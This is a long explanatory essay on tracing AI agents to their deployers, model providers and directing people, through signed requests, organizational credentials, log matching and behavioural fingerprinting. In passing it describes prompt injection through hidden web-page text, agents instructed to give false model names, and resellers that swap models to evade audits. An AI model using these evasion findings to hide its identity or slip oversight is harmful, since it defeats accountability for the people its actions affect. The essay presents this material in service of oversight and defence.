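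The choice also affects how quickly revoking an agent's credentials takes effect. If the hotel checks them at every call, the agent loses access at its next call. If it checks them only at the start of a session, an agent that is already connected may keep access until the session ends. The Chinese system uses per-call proofs for services that require accountability and lets other services accept calls without them.

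More detailed records make an agent easier to hold to account, but also easier to track. Every proof that the agent gives a hotel carries the same agent identifier, so the hotel can link a question about wheelchair access to a later one about refunds for medical reasons. The proofs that services store also form a large body of data that courts can demand, and *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* describes this as part of the design. Chan and colleagues add that timestamps and details of an agent's activities could reveal its user even if the identifier doesn't.

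How long an identifier lasts matters as much as how detailed the record is. McGuinness recommends that platforms end an instance when its task or session ends, so that its identifier doesn't become a lasting pseudonym for the user. The hotel could then have a complete, signed record of Ruth's wedding booking without being able to link it to her next holiday. But a hotel that blocks an abusive instance won't recognize the same user's next one.

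Even per-message signatures cover only what passes through a service that checks them. If an agent causes harm by some other route, investigators have to rely on conventional evidence.

### Stopping a copy and answering for it

An instance ID has clear advantages over websites' existing tools for shutting down a single malfunctioning agent. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that makes recommendations across many services until it malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums. A forum can revoke the agent's API token and block its IP address, but the agent can still move on to other services using different tokens. If the agent presents the same ID everywhere, several forums can report that ID to the deployer, which can find the instance and shut it down. This depends on the deployer responding, and Chan and colleagues admit that it might not.

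The ID also narrows any later search of the logs. Wayfare's engineer can open the log for 7f3a91 without reading through other customers' trips, and a court can order Wayfare to produce only that log.

None of this gives the hotel anyone to hold responsible. A running copy of a program has no money and cannot appear in court, and shutting it down doesn't compensate the hotel for its empty rooms. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* divides the path to a legal remedy into two links, one from the action to the agent and one from the agent to its principal. An instance ID provides only the first link. Chan and colleagues also treat binding an agent to a legal identity as separate from giving it an ID.

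In practice, an instance ID can be traced to a person only through whoever issued it. Chan and colleagues left open how IDs would work for people who run agents themselves, without a deployer. If an agent on somebody's laptop generates its own identifier, the porter in Lyon can block that identifier but has no one to contact about it.

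## The deploying organization as the default anchor

An instance ID identifies which copy of an agent is misbehaving, but someone reporting the problem still needs a company to contact. The usual proposal is to make the deployer that contact, and to verify the deployer's identity by default whenever an agent visits a website.

The argument for identifying an agent by its deploying organization starts from the need for someone who can stop the agent and preserve its logs when it does harm. That is usually the deployer. Organizations also already appear in public registers, so naming one exposes little. And there are far fewer deployers than instances or users, so checking them all is practical. If this is right, a hotel should ask every agent which organization runs it, and ask for more only when a lot is at stake.

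*Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a discussion paper from GLEIF, the foundation behind a worldwide register of companies, comes close to this position. GLEIF doubts that the industry will soon agree on a permanent identity for agents, whose many software parts keep changing, and suggests that it may be enough for now to know who controls an agent and what it is allowed to do. GLEIF's chief executive, Kech (2026), adds in *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity* that the organization stays the same while the technology around it changes. GLEIF has an interest in this conclusion because it would supply the identities, but readers can check the premises independently.

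### Do the premises hold?

As with the four hundred rooms, Wayfare can stop Ruth's agent and Ruth can't. Wayfare can also cancel the agent's passwords and save the log before it is routinely deleted. OpenAI could cut off Wayfare's API key, but that would halt every agent Wayfare runs.

Sometimes two companies share this power. GLEIF describes an arrangement that Anthropic announced in May 2026, in which the agent's main loop runs on Anthropic's infrastructure while its tools run inside the customer's systems. Either company could presumably interrupt the agent, and each would hold part of the record. GLEIF also notes that a cloud host may hold an agent's signing keys, which changes "who can be compelled or compromised". It is therefore safer to identify the deployer by who can end the process than by the name on the product.

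The privacy premise mostly holds for larger companies, since a web request that names a firm with 200 employees reveals little about any of them. It is weaker for a sole trader, whose business name may be their own. An August draft of *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the technical standard for signed web requests, prohibited tying a signing key to a specific human. The September version only warns that such a key exposes personal information and could help others track its owner. A deployer's name can also reveal information about its users. If a fertility clinic runs a travel agent for its patients, a hotel that sees the clinic's name can infer that the guest is a patient there.

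Also, not all organizations are in a register that a foreign hotel's software could easily check. Each organization in GLEIF's register has a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI). Kech told Trade Treasury Payments, a trade publication, that the 3 million existing LEIs cover what capital markets need. A travel start-up that trades no securities has had little reason to get one.

Checking deployers instead of individual agents means far fewer checks, at least inside companies. Kalyanasundaram, in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, cites an industry estimate that machine identities, which include API keys and service accounts as well as agents, outnumber human ones by about 144 to 1. At that ratio, a firm with 1,000 employees has 144,000 machine identities but only one legal name. Someone could reasonably spend half an hour checking the name manually, but not half an hour on each machine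 identity. However, Singh (2026), in *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth*, describes hundreds of thousands of independent operators, many of them individuals or small businesses. If everybody ran their own agent, there would be as many deployers as users, and checking deployers would no longer reduce the work.

### Checking a signed request

ChatGPT's browser already signs its web requests, and an IETF working group is standardizing the method as Web Bot Auth. The group's charter, IETF's *Web Bot Auth*, covers proof that an automated client belongs to a particular company or developer. It excludes end-user authentication and traffic between agents and interfaces that no human is meant to read. The charter scheduled a finished specification for April 2026, but the group's first version of the main draft dates from September.

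If Wayfare adopted the method, a booking request would go through these steps:

1. Wayfare publishes a key file at a fixed place on its website, as OpenAI does, and keeps the matching private key to itself.
2. Before the agent sends a request, Wayfare's software signs parts of it with the private key. The signed parts include the hotel's web address, Wayfare's own address, and the times at which the signature begins and expires.
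3. The hotel's server, or Cloudflare on the hotel's behalf, reads Wayfare's address from the request and fetches the key file, unless it already has a recent copy.
4. The server finds the key that the request refers to and checks the signature. It has to find that key in Wayfare's file. If it accepted any key it had ever seen, an impostor could sign with a key from another site and pass as Wayfare.
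5. If the signature is valid, the hotel records Wayfare's address as the sender and decides whether to admit, slow down or block the agent.

Meunier and Major write that this proves only that someone who holds a key published at Wayfare's address signed the message. It "says nothing about who operates the Agent", or about whether the agent is harmless or the request authorized. Anyone can set up a website, use it for a month and move to another. The protocol is for honest clients that want websites to recognize them again. A related draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), lets signers publish a "card" with their identity, purpose and expected rate of requests, but the signers write these cards themselves.

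The signature may also cover less of the request than the hotel assumes. A minimal signature covers the hotel's web address but not the contents of the booking form, so it could show that Wayfare's software contacted the hotel that evening but not that it asked for 400 rooms. Wayfare can fix this by also signing a hash of the form. Meunier and Major leave that optional because most automated traffic only reads pages, but a hotel that takes bookings from agents should require it.

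Cloudflare built a product on this method in August 2025. Lee's *The age of agents* defines "signed agents" as agents that end users generally direct, whose infrastructure or remote browsing platform signs their requests, and that follow Cloudflare's policy. The first four were ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare's documentation page *cf.bot_management.signed_agent* says that such agents, including ChatGPT agent, have since been placed among its verified bots and agents and labeled "intermediary". Under Lee's definition, the company that signs may only be renting out the browser, so a website that treats the signer as the deployer will sometimes contact the wrong company.

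### Checking a company's credentials

The hotel can't sue a web address, because a web address is not a legal person. The verifiable Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), or vLEI, is a cryptographic credential meant to connect software to a registered organization. It lets an organization prove that an LEI is its own. The LEI dates from the aftermath of the global financial crisis, when the G20 wanted more transparency in derivatives markets.

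The credentials form a chain. As IETF's *AGTP-LEI* (2026) explains, GLEIF is at the top and accredits issuers, which give credentials to organizations. Other credentials identify people who hold official roles in those organizations. GLEIF now proposes to add, at the bottom, an "Agent Mandate Credential" that an authorized person would issue to an agent.

GLEIF's example is a chief financial officer who lets a treasury agent exchange currencies. The officer issues a mandate that sets out the permitted actions, a maximum amount (say €50,000) and an end date. To make an exchange, the agent sends the payment company its instruction and the whole chain of credentials. Before paying, the company traces the chain from the mandate through the officer and the employer to GLEIF, confirms that no one has revoked the mandate, and checks that the exchange is within the limits. Each of the agent's actions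 leaves a signed record that can be used in later disputes.

This is much stronger evidence than a signed web request, but it discloses more, because the full chain identifies the officer as well as the company. A payment company has good reason to want the officer's identity, but a hotel usually doesn't, so the deploying company's own credential should be enough to book a room in Lyon.

The agent's part of the chain is still a proposal. GLEIF has yet to define the credential's exact fields or a standard way for payment companies to check it. Kech points to Agent-Anchor, a prototype that lets customers check during a call whether a voice agent belongs to the company it claims to represent. It was a runner-up in one category of GLEIF's hackathon in December 2025. The company-level credential is further along. Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance*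 reports on a trial with the Bank for International Settlements aimed at sparing businesses repeated identity checks when they open accounts abroad.

### Three companies behind one booking

Brandt, an imaginary machine-tool maker in Hamburg, buys Wayfare's assistant for its sales staff. The assistant runs on Wayfare's servers but opens web pages in a remote browser that Wayfare rents from Portside, also imaginary. Portside signs every request its browsers send. A Brandt employee asks for twelve rooms during a trade fair, but a bug makes the assistant book another twelve every few minutes.

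The signature names Portside, so that is where the porter calls.

| | Portside, browser platform | Wayfare, software firm | Brandt, business customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the signature name it? | Yes | No | No |
| What can it stop? | The browser session | The agent | The payment card, and the task if the app has a working stop button |
| What records might it have? | Pages visited, and Wayfare's account | The agent's steps, and Brandt's account | The employee's instruction |

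Portside can close the session in seconds, but Wayfare's agent may then open another browser, possibly on a rival platform with a different signature. The porter can reach Wayfare, the deployer, only if Portside knows its customer and answers the phone at night. Singh objects to platform signing because it places accountability on the platform and not on the party that directs the agent. The agent also loses its identity, and any access that websites have granted it, when it moves to another platform.

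One remedy is for Wayfare to sign as well. Cloudflare already separates the two roles in its own products. Lee explains that its URL Scanner runs on Browser Rendering, a remote browser that Cloudflare also offers to customers, but always uses its own signature because Cloudflare directs the scanner's traffic. Meunier and Major describe a similar case in which an agent signs a request and the remote browser adds a second signature that covers the first. This shows that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorized the browser to act for it. That is enough for the porter, since Wayfare's address is now in the request. A court deciding who pays for the rooms would want more evidence, and neither signature identifies Brandt.

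If Brandt installs the software on its own servers instead, Brandt becomes the deployer. Wayfare might be able to withdraw the licence, but it couldn't end the process or open the logs. A signature made with Wayfare's key would therefore send the porter to the wrong company. The agent's key should belong to whoever runs the agent, and the platform can add its own signature. If only the platform signs, it should have to know its customers and pass urgent complaints to them at once.

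### Longer chains

Agents can also hire other companies' agents. If Wayfare's assistant hired a visa agent, which hired a translation agent, no single deployer could stop all three. Kalyanasundaram argues that every agent needs an owner who is liable for it, and that retiring an agent should also cancel the identities and permissions of its sub-agents. One company can arrange this internally, but across three companies it depends on each acting on the others' notices.

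Checking the entire chain for every request would be slow, and GLEIF expects the cost to rise with the length of the chain and the number of transactions. A payment company can save money by reusing an earlier check, but it may then rely on a mandate revoked since that check. GLEIF also hasn't settled whether an agent may pass its mandate to a sub-agent or each sub-agent needs its own credential.

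The hotel only needs to know who runs the agent it is dealing with. That deployer needs to know who hired its agent and whom its agent hired, so that an investigator can follow the chain from one company to the next. This is slower than using a complete credential chain and fails if any company along the way has kept no records, but hotels don't have to learn their customers' business relationships.

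### Shell companies

A fraudster can register a company with no staff or assets, buy a domain and sign every request correctly. The hotel would learn the company's true name but get no answer when it called. *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?* (Kech, 2026), by GLEIF's chief executive, argues that the law already assigns responsibility but that we lack a way to prove who stands behind an agent. Such a method could perfectly prove that a shell company is responsible, but the company would still have no money.

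The vLEI would make this somewhat harder because a person with an official role has to authorize the agent, but fraudsters can pay someone to lend their name. A better check would test whether the deployer can stop its agents, as the argument assumes. For example, someone could call its emergency number at night and ask it to halt a test agent. Websites could also keep spending limits low for new deployers or require a deposit, although deposits would shut out some honest small firms too. None of these measures would stop a well-funded attacker. Verifying deployers is more useful against careless companies, which probably cause most runaway bookings.

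### Agents that people run at home

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can install on their own computers. If Ruth ran it on her laptop, she would be both the deployer and the directing person, so verifying the deployer would mean verifying Ruth, and the privacy premise would no longer hold. The assumption about logs would also fail, because the only copy of the logs could be on the laptop of the person under investigation.

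Ruth would also struggle to prove anything. Web Bot Auth requires a stable web address for the key file, and Singh points out that many individuals don't have one, so websites treat their agents as anonymous bots and turn them away. He proposes a shared directory that publishes many people's public keys while each person keeps their own private key. To join, Ruth would sign a fresh random challenge to prove that she holds the private key. She could appear under a pseudonym, and the directory would state whether it verifies its members' possession of a key, control of a domain, or legal identity. Singh would give each member a separate address, since websites might otherwise block the whole directory because of one abuser.

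Singh runs software of this kind, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the design does close part of the gap. The directory can withdraw Ruth's key, and his software tells websites to refresh their copies every 300 seconds, while the main draft's example allows a day. That delay also determines how long a stolen key keeps working. But withdrawing the key only locks the agent out of websites that check signatures. Ruth is asleep at three in the morning, so the program keeps running until she wakes up and closes it.

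*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that would let websites separate wanted from unwanted traffic and limit its volume without linking a request to a particular sender. This would suit a home agent that compares hotel prices, but if the agent booked a room, the system would give the hotel nobody to contact.

For now, a hotel could let unverified home agents read its pages but ask them for a verified contact before they book. It shouldn't treat every unsigned visitor as suspect. Meunier and Major note that most web requests are unsigned, and that a website can't tell from a missing signature whether the sender is a bot or is hiding something.

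### Who keeps the list

Most hotels will use a list instead of investigating deployers themselves, and whoever keeps the list can decide which agents get in. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, accepts the signatures but objects to Cloudflare's position as the arbiter. Bot operators had to apply, comply with Cloudflare's policy and generate enough traffic, and Cloudflare dropped them if they became inactive. Nemethi calls this both quality control for paying customers and gatekeeping for the rest of the web.

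An older version of Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* required bots to make more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains, because Cloudflare needed to find them in its sampled data. An agent that looks at forty hotel pages for Ruth would not qualify, however well it behaved. Cloudflare's *Signed agents* describes a process in which the company reviews each submission, tells rejected applicants the reason, and removes services from a global allowlist if they break its rules.

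Websites don't have to use Cloudflare's list. They can fetch a deployer's key and check the signature without Cloudflare. PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* reports that other organizations can publish lists in the same format and that websites can choose which to trust. Under its charter, the IETF working group is also supposed to avoid architectural bottlenecks and address the effects on the openness of the web. These are real safeguards, but a small hotel will probably keep its provider's default settings, and a rival list is little help to an agent that most websites exclude by default.

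Exclusion would also make agents harder to trace. An honest developer who can't get on the list has a reason to disguise their agents as ordinary browsers, as some scrapers do, and website operators would then have no one to contact. Lists would serve safety better if they admitted any deployer that proved it could be reached and could stop its agents, regardless of traffic, and let each website operator decide whether to allow those agents.

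## The underlying model and its provider

An agent that never signs its requests may still depend on a model provider that knows its deployer. If Wayfare's assistant began booking rooms at the Lyon hotel without signing its requests, OpenAI's model would still be choosing each step, and OpenAI would still have Wayfare's account details and could suspend the account. But this helps the porter only if someone works out that OpenAI is the company to ask, and OpenAI works out which of its customers is responsible.

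### Model, version and server

"It was running GPT" can refer to three facts about an agent: which model it uses, which version of that model, and which company serves it. Suppose Wayfare takes one of OpenAI's models, fine-tunes it (trains it further) on hotel correspondence, and calls the result through Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI developed the model, Wayfare made the version, and Microsoft serves it. Someone who complained to OpenAI would name the right model, but OpenAI might have no record of the booking.

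Knowing the model's name helps people deal with faults shared by agents that run on it. If a hidden instruction on a web page makes one agent hand over card numbers, other agents on the same model may do so too, and researchers who know the model can test for the fault without the deployer's help. The version shows whether a given agent has received a fix. It also shows whether published safety tests apply, since Wayfare's extra training may have undone what the tests measured. With the serving company's name, the porter can contact someone able to search the logs, close the account and warn other customers.

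### What the deployer declares

Wayfare could state what it uses. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose an "agent bill of materials", drawing on a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI labs, regulators and industry. It would list the models an agent uses, the evaluations the model or agent has gone through, and the company that provides the agent. The agent would register this list in advance with a third party, as part of an "agent profile" that counterparties might be able to query. The proposal followed the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Investigators eventually traced the breach to OpenAI's agents, but Hadfield et al. warn that future attacks could be harder to attribute.

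Their examples do not include the model's version or the company that serves it. Both should be included, because an investigator who has only a model's name must still guess which company's logs to ask for.

A bill of materials proves only what someone registered on a particular day. The deployer can switch models later or lie from the start. Adding a hash of the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves) does not solve this because, as Ramil and colleagues point out, nothing checks a hash in a credential against the model that is running.

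Asking an agent which model it runs on is usually less reliable than asking its deployer. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) asked 25 models to identify themselves, ten times each, and only 20 of the 250 answers named the exact model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified itself as OpenAI's GPT-4o mini all ten times.

Agents name their underlying model more accurately when they must give a name to get something. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoy services that offered attacking agents passwords and keys in exchange for a model name. Agents often tried placeholders and the names of retired models, which the decoys rejected. The first plausible name was correct in 84% to 90% of runs, depending on the decoy. But the method's accuracy fell from 95% to 8% when the researchers simply instructed six models to give a false name.

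Declaring the model also creates a security risk. Yan and colleagues treat identification as a form of attack, since a malicious website that knows which model an agent uses can choose hidden instructions that work on it. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) adds that a website could run up the user's bill by serving pages designed to make that particular model reason at length. The Lyon hotel has little use for the model's name, so the registry should show that field only to investigators and security staff.

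### Searching the provider's logs

Suppose the agent behind the 5,000 fake reviews had carried no ID. The travel site has the text of each review and the time it arrived. The agent's model probably wrote that text, so the provider's logs should contain the same sentences in responses from shortly before. The provider can search that period for a few long, unusual sentences, find the request that produced them, and use its API key to look up the account. If the customer also sends safety identifiers, the request will include a code that identifies one of the customer's users.

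How much a match proves depends on the text. A 40-word sentence that appears in only one response, two seconds before it appears on the travel site, is very strong evidence. A short phrase like "Twelve rooms, please" is weak evidence because it could have come from any of thousands of conversations. If an agent only clicks, there is no text to match, and the provider would have to compare click times and page addresses instead. A deployer can also prevent a match by having other software rephrase or translate the text before posting it.

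Even a perfect match shows only that a request from a particular account produced the words. It does not show that the account holder wanted them posted or even made the request, since accounts are sometimes stolen.

The provider may also no longer have the logs. OpenAI keeps them for 30 days by default and has an arrangement under which it stores nothing. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that Google's "no-logging" option kept records for 72 hours. A harmed website should therefore ask the provider to preserve its logs immediately, and argue later about who may see them.

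The provider itself can search everyone's conversations for one agent's words, so outsiders don't have to read any of them. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting access to approved queries or specific records, and giving investigators the minimum they need. For the reviews, that could be one customer's name and the time of one request.

This works only if the investigator knows which provider to ask. They could send the same sentences to every large provider, but then several companies would search their customers' conversations needlessly. Identifying the model first would leave fewer providers to ask.

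### Recognizing a model by its habits

*AdaptPrint* (2026) defines a fingerprint as a signature that characterizes a specific model and distinguishes it from others. A fingerprint usually comes from the model's existing behaviour, unlike a watermark, which someone adds deliberately. Black-box fingerprinting uses only the model's observable behaviour, not its weights.

Yan and colleagues look for models' habits by asking questions that have no right answer. When they asked four models to pick a board-game token, all four chose the meeple (a small wooden figure) every time. With the meeple removed from the options, one model nearly always chose a knight, and the others a thimble, a cone and a car. The researchers used AI models to write 275 questions, kept the 30 that drew the most varied answers, and removed options from them in the same way.

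They then asked each model each question about 50 times and recorded how often it chose each option. When an unknown agent answers, the method calculates how probable its answers would be for every model on file and picks the model for which they are most probable. If model A chooses "red" 80% of the time and model B 10% of the time, one "red" makes A eight times as likely as B, assuming they started out equally likely. Three independent answers that each favor A by that ratio make it 512 times as likely. In practice, the calculation adds logarithms to avoid multiplying many small numbers. A website can present the questions as a CAPTCHA, and none of the agents in the experiments refused to answer.

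Pasquini and colleagues look at writing style instead. Their decoys require the agent to write documents such as a risk assessment before it gets any passwords, and a classifier compares the wording with samples from known models. Lugoloobi and colleagues use a script on each page to passively record clicks, scrolling, key presses and the pauses in between while agents look up facts on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon.

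| Study | Evidence | Models | Usual result | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Answers to 10 questions | 25 | 99.0% correct | Inside four real agents, with seven models: 94.1%, rising to 99.7% after 30 answers |
| Pasquini and colleagues | Declared name, or writing style if there is none | 15 | 90–92% correct | Six models told to hide their identity: writing style alone falls from 81% to 77% |
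| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Clicks, scrolling and timing | 14 | Average F1 score of about 0.75 | With different browsing software: near chance, but 0.74–0.81 after training on both kinds |

The 96% F1 score that Lugoloobi and colleagues report in their summary is for the model that was easiest to identify, on one set of tasks. An F1 score accounts for both missed and false identifications, and a perfect score is 100%.

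The software around a model can change how it behaves. OpenClaw, an agent that people run at home, adds a warning that outside content is untrusted. With this warning, ten answers were enough to identify Claude Sonnet 5 only 67.1% of the time, compared with 96.5% for thirty answers. Instructions can have a larger effect. When Lugoloobi and colleagues prescribed a fixed browsing procedure in the prompt for one shopping task, their classifier's score fell from 0.917 to 0.443, but retraining it on agents that followed the procedure brought it back to 0.955. Random delays between clicks also stopped working once the researchers retrained the classifier. An investigator who knows how the suspect disguised the agent can retrain a classifier too, but investigators often won't know this.

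The small drop from 81% to 77% in the decoy study is encouraging, but it comes from six models on one task, with a classifier already trained on those models' behavior. Across all 15 models, writing style alone gave the right answer only about half the time, which is enough to decide which provider to ask first but far too unreliable to support an accusation.

Fine-tuning is harder to assess. A fine-tuned model seems to pose no special problem if the tester has already sampled it. Lugoloobi and colleagues included one, UI-TARS-1.5, and recognized it with an F1 score of 92.1% on one shopping task, although the model it was built from was not among the candidates. But no tester would have sampled Wayfare's private version. Yan and colleagues expect a fine-tuned variant to look like a different model if its preferences have shifted enough. With 20 known models and five unknown ones, their method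 recognized 89.9% of the unknown ones as unknown, while wrongly rejecting about 5% of the known ones.

Knowing that a model is unfamiliar doesn't reveal what it was built from. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) says inferring a model's lineage from queries alone is challenging, and points to a large gap between query-only methods and methods that can inspect the weights. Access to the weights permits more targeted tests, but *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) cautions that it doesn't guarantee higher accuracy.

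### Signed evidence from the hardware

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can report what software it has loaded. The chip calculates a hash of the software and signs it with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. If that software also hashes the model's weights when it loads them, the signed report can include that hash too. A customer checks the manufacturer's signature and compares the weights' hash with one that the model's developer has published.

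This is better evidence than a declaration or a fingerprint, because a seller who swaps the model can't produce the expected hash without breaking into the hardware. But a signed report about a machine doesn't prove that a particular answer came from it. A dishonest seller could show customers a report from a genuine server and send their requests to a different one. To prevent this, the protected software has to sign each answer with a key that never leaves it.

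Customers also have to check what the report covers. Ramil and colleagues note that SPIFFE, a common standard for cloud software, identifies the running server or container but not the model weights inside it. They leave trusted hardware out of their own design so that it works on ordinary machines. That is sensible for an open system, but it gives up the strongest available evidence of which model is running.

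Even a perfect report can't single out one agent, because all agents that run exact copies of the same weights share one hash. One may be booking Ruth's room while another sends spam, because they have different instructions, tools and memory, which a hash of the weights doesn't cover. The hash does rule out every agent that runs other weights, which helps when investigators have a list of suspects. But changing a single number in the file produces an unrelated hash, so the hash can't show that a lightly fine-tuned copy is related to the original.

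### Models that no company serves

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it. If they run it on their own computer, no provider can log their requests or close their account. The developer's name then identifies only the company that released the model, perhaps a year ago, and that company does not know who is using it.

Pasquini and colleagues describe a hacking campaign in which the security firm Palo Alto Networks identified the model as DeepSeek and the agent software as Hermes Agent from logs and settings the attacker had accidentally exposed. DeepSeek serves its models itself and also publishes their weights, so the requests could have gone to DeepSeek, to another company that hosts its models, or to the attacker's own hardware. In the first two cases, the company running the model may have logs. An open-weight model prevents investigators from tracing an agent through a model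 provider only when the person who runs the agent also runs the model.

Chan and colleagues argue that cloud companies, which rent out the hardware, could help oversee large deployments, which use enough computing power to be noticeable. A thousand agents on rented chips leave a customer record and a bill, unlike a single agent on a laptop. However, a cloud company that notices heavy use still has to find out whether the chips are running agents.

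Fingerprinting still has some value here. If only the developer serves the model, investigators know whom to ask, and if the model is open-weight, they can turn to hosting companies early. The fingerprint also makes it possible to warn people about a shared fault, but the warning has to be public because nobody has a complete list of users. OpenAI can email every customer that uses a faulty model and then withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

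### Agents that switch models

Wayfare may use an expensive model to plan a trip and a cheap one from another company to write the emails. Its bill of materials would have to list both, and each provider would have only part of the record. Log matching can still work in this case. A model's programming interface typically keeps no memory between calls, so the agent's software resends the conversation with each call. If the cheap model writes an email and the planning model then takes over again, the planning model's prompt will include that email. Providers should therefore search prompts as well as responses, although a match in a prompt shows only that the text passed through, not that their model wrote it.

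Fingerprints are less reliable when one model takes over from another. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) had one model continue conversations started by another and found that the second model imitated the style of the earlier turns. When a DeepSeek model took over from Claude Sonnet, a text classifier's detection rate was 72%, compared with 97% when DeepSeek had written the whole conversation. For Claude Haiku, a cheaper model from the same company as Sonnet, the rate fell from 87% to 54%. An investigator who fingerprints the emails might therefore go to the provider of the planning model, even though a different model wrote them.

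Tian studied resellers that switch models to save money. In the experiment's eight-turn conversations, switching to a cheaper model after the fourth turn cut the bill by 52% to 61%. Long conversations also changed how genuine models answered simple test questions such as "pick a random number", so a test for switching that was calibrated on fresh conversations wrongly flagged the real Sonnet in 28% of long sessions and one of Google's Gemma models in all of them.

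Tian's remedy is to send the same conversation to the official model several times and check whether the suspect reply differs noticeably from the official ones. This method wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest sessions and caught 81% of substitutions after four turns, using 16 extra calls that cost about $0.45 for Sonnet. It requires the full conversation and an official account, so Wayfare could use it to check a supplier, but the hotel could not because it has neither.

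### Sellers that substitute a model

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) examined "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the official providers don't sell it. It found 17 such services, which 187 academic papers had used. Individuals who disclosed no clear identity ran 15 of the services, and four had shut down by the time of writing.

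The researchers then tested 24 model offerings from three of the services. Eleven failed a fingerprint test. Two of the services sold models as GPT-5 that most resembled GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open-weight model. In a trial with known models, the same test wrongly flagged 3% of genuine offerings, so chance would explain about one of the eleven failures. The result can't be extended to the other 14 services, and a fingerprint match is evidence of substitution but doesn't prove it.

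Passing the test doesn't mean the model behaves as it should. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint at all three services, yet its accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% from Google directly. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the sellers had cut the amount of reasoning the model was allowed to do. Sellers can also evade audits. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) cites research in which they did so by compressing the model or by substituting another for only a random share of requests.

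If Wayfare bought "GPT-5" from such a service, its bill of materials could be false without Wayfare knowing. If the text came from a model on someone else's server, OpenAI would find nothing when it searched its logs for the hotel's emails. If the reseller did pass the requests on to OpenAI, the search would lead to the reseller's account. Closing that account would cut off all the reseller's customers, and finding Wayfare would depend on the reseller, who may have kept no records. If a reseller documents its suppliers and knows its customers, tracing the emails only requires contacting one more company. Providers could reasonably require both as a condition of resale.

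### When to call the provider

If a request carries Wayfare's signature, the porter should call Wayfare, since OpenAI would only have to pass the message on. Contacting the provider is fastest when the agent gives no sign of its deployer, one company serves the model directly to that deployer, and the incident is recent enough for logs to exist. One distinctive paragraph may then be enough to find the customer. OpenAI could forward the complaint to Wayfare's emergency contact without telling the hotel who the customer is, preserve the logs, and suspend the account only if the harm continues and nobody responds.

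Contacting the provider is no help if the agent runs an open-weight model on its owner's computer, and is of little help if the logs have expired or the agent's access goes through an anonymous reseller. A careful attacker can arrange any of these. Provider records are therefore most likely to help with malfunctioning agents, careless deployers, and attackers who want the strongest models and can get them only from their providers.

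## The person directing the agent

Suppose an investigator follows OpenAI's logs to Wayfare, and Wayfare's logs to a customer account. The investigator still may not know the directing person, the human who told the agent to act, because the account may be in someone else's name.

When Ruth books her own trip through her own account, she fills every human role. In a business, different people often fill these roles. Suppose Paula owns a touring theatre as a sole trader. Denis, her bookkeeper, opened the theatre's Wayfare account in his own name. Ines, the stage manager, configured the agent, connected it to the theatre's payment card, and told it to hold rooms while it compares prices. Leo, an actor, then asks it to find eight rooms in Lyon.

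| Person | Role | Where the name might appear | What they can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Directing person | Wayfare's logs, if he has his own login | What he wanted |
| Denis | Account holder | Wayfare's customer records | Who else can use the account |
| Ines | Employee who configured the agent | The history of the agent's settings | Why the agent holds rooms |
| Paula | Principal | The payment card | Whether Leo was allowed to book for the theatre |

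The agent follows both instructions and holds eight rooms at each of thirty hotels. Leo wanted only eight of those 240 rooms. The agent held the rest because of Ines's setting, so she in effect directed the holds, although Leo directed the search. If Wayfare's records have a single field for "user", the hotels' complaints will go to Denis, who knows the least about what happened.

Some actions have no directing person. Suppose Ines also set the agent to rebook rooms whenever a railway's data feed reports a cancelled train, and then left the theatre. A year later the feed malfunctions overnight, and the agent books rooms for forty journeys that nobody is making. Ines gave no instruction that night and no longer has access to the agent, though one could still call her the directing person because she wrote the rule. The hotels need Wayfare to stop the agent and Paula to discuss the bill.

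Such cases may become more common. CPO Magazine's *Estonia Plans Digital IDs for AI Agents for Accountability Purposes* reports that Argentina is drafting laws to register businesses made up of AI agents as "non-human corporations". Such a corporation could be the principal for thousands of actions that no human requested.

Someone other than the user can also direct an agent. If an attacker takes over Leo's agent with hidden text on a web page, the agent follows the attacker's instructions, and investigators who trace it to Leo will find a victim rather than the attacker.

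### The case for naming someone

When an agent reserves 400 rooms, the hotel can't tell from the booking whether the user meant to sabotage it, worded a request badly or ran into a bug. The cause matters because sabotage should go to the police, while a bug needs an engineer. The instruction in Wayfare's log may show which it was. If the instruction is ambiguous, someone has to question the person who wrote it, because only a human can have intended the harm in the legal sense.

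Flanagan thinks liability may be the most compelling reason to identify an agent that does anything consequential. Her examples are an agent that exceeds its user's budget, one that buys something its user told it not to buy, and one that leaks confidential information during a legitimate task. In these cases, though, the user is likely to be the one complaining, so there is no need to find out who the user is. A reliable record of the user's instructions and the agent's actions would help more.

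Knowing the user's name matters more when the user is the one causing harm. Suppose Wayfare closes the account of a man who used its agent to run rental scams, and he signs up with a rival company an hour later. If both companies use OpenAI's models and hash email addresses in the same way, OpenAI will receive the same safety identifier from both and could notice the match. But he would have a new identifier if he signed up with a new email address, and OpenAI would receive nothing from the rival if it used Anthropic's models. To recognize him reliably, the companies would have to check something he can't easily replace, such as a passport.

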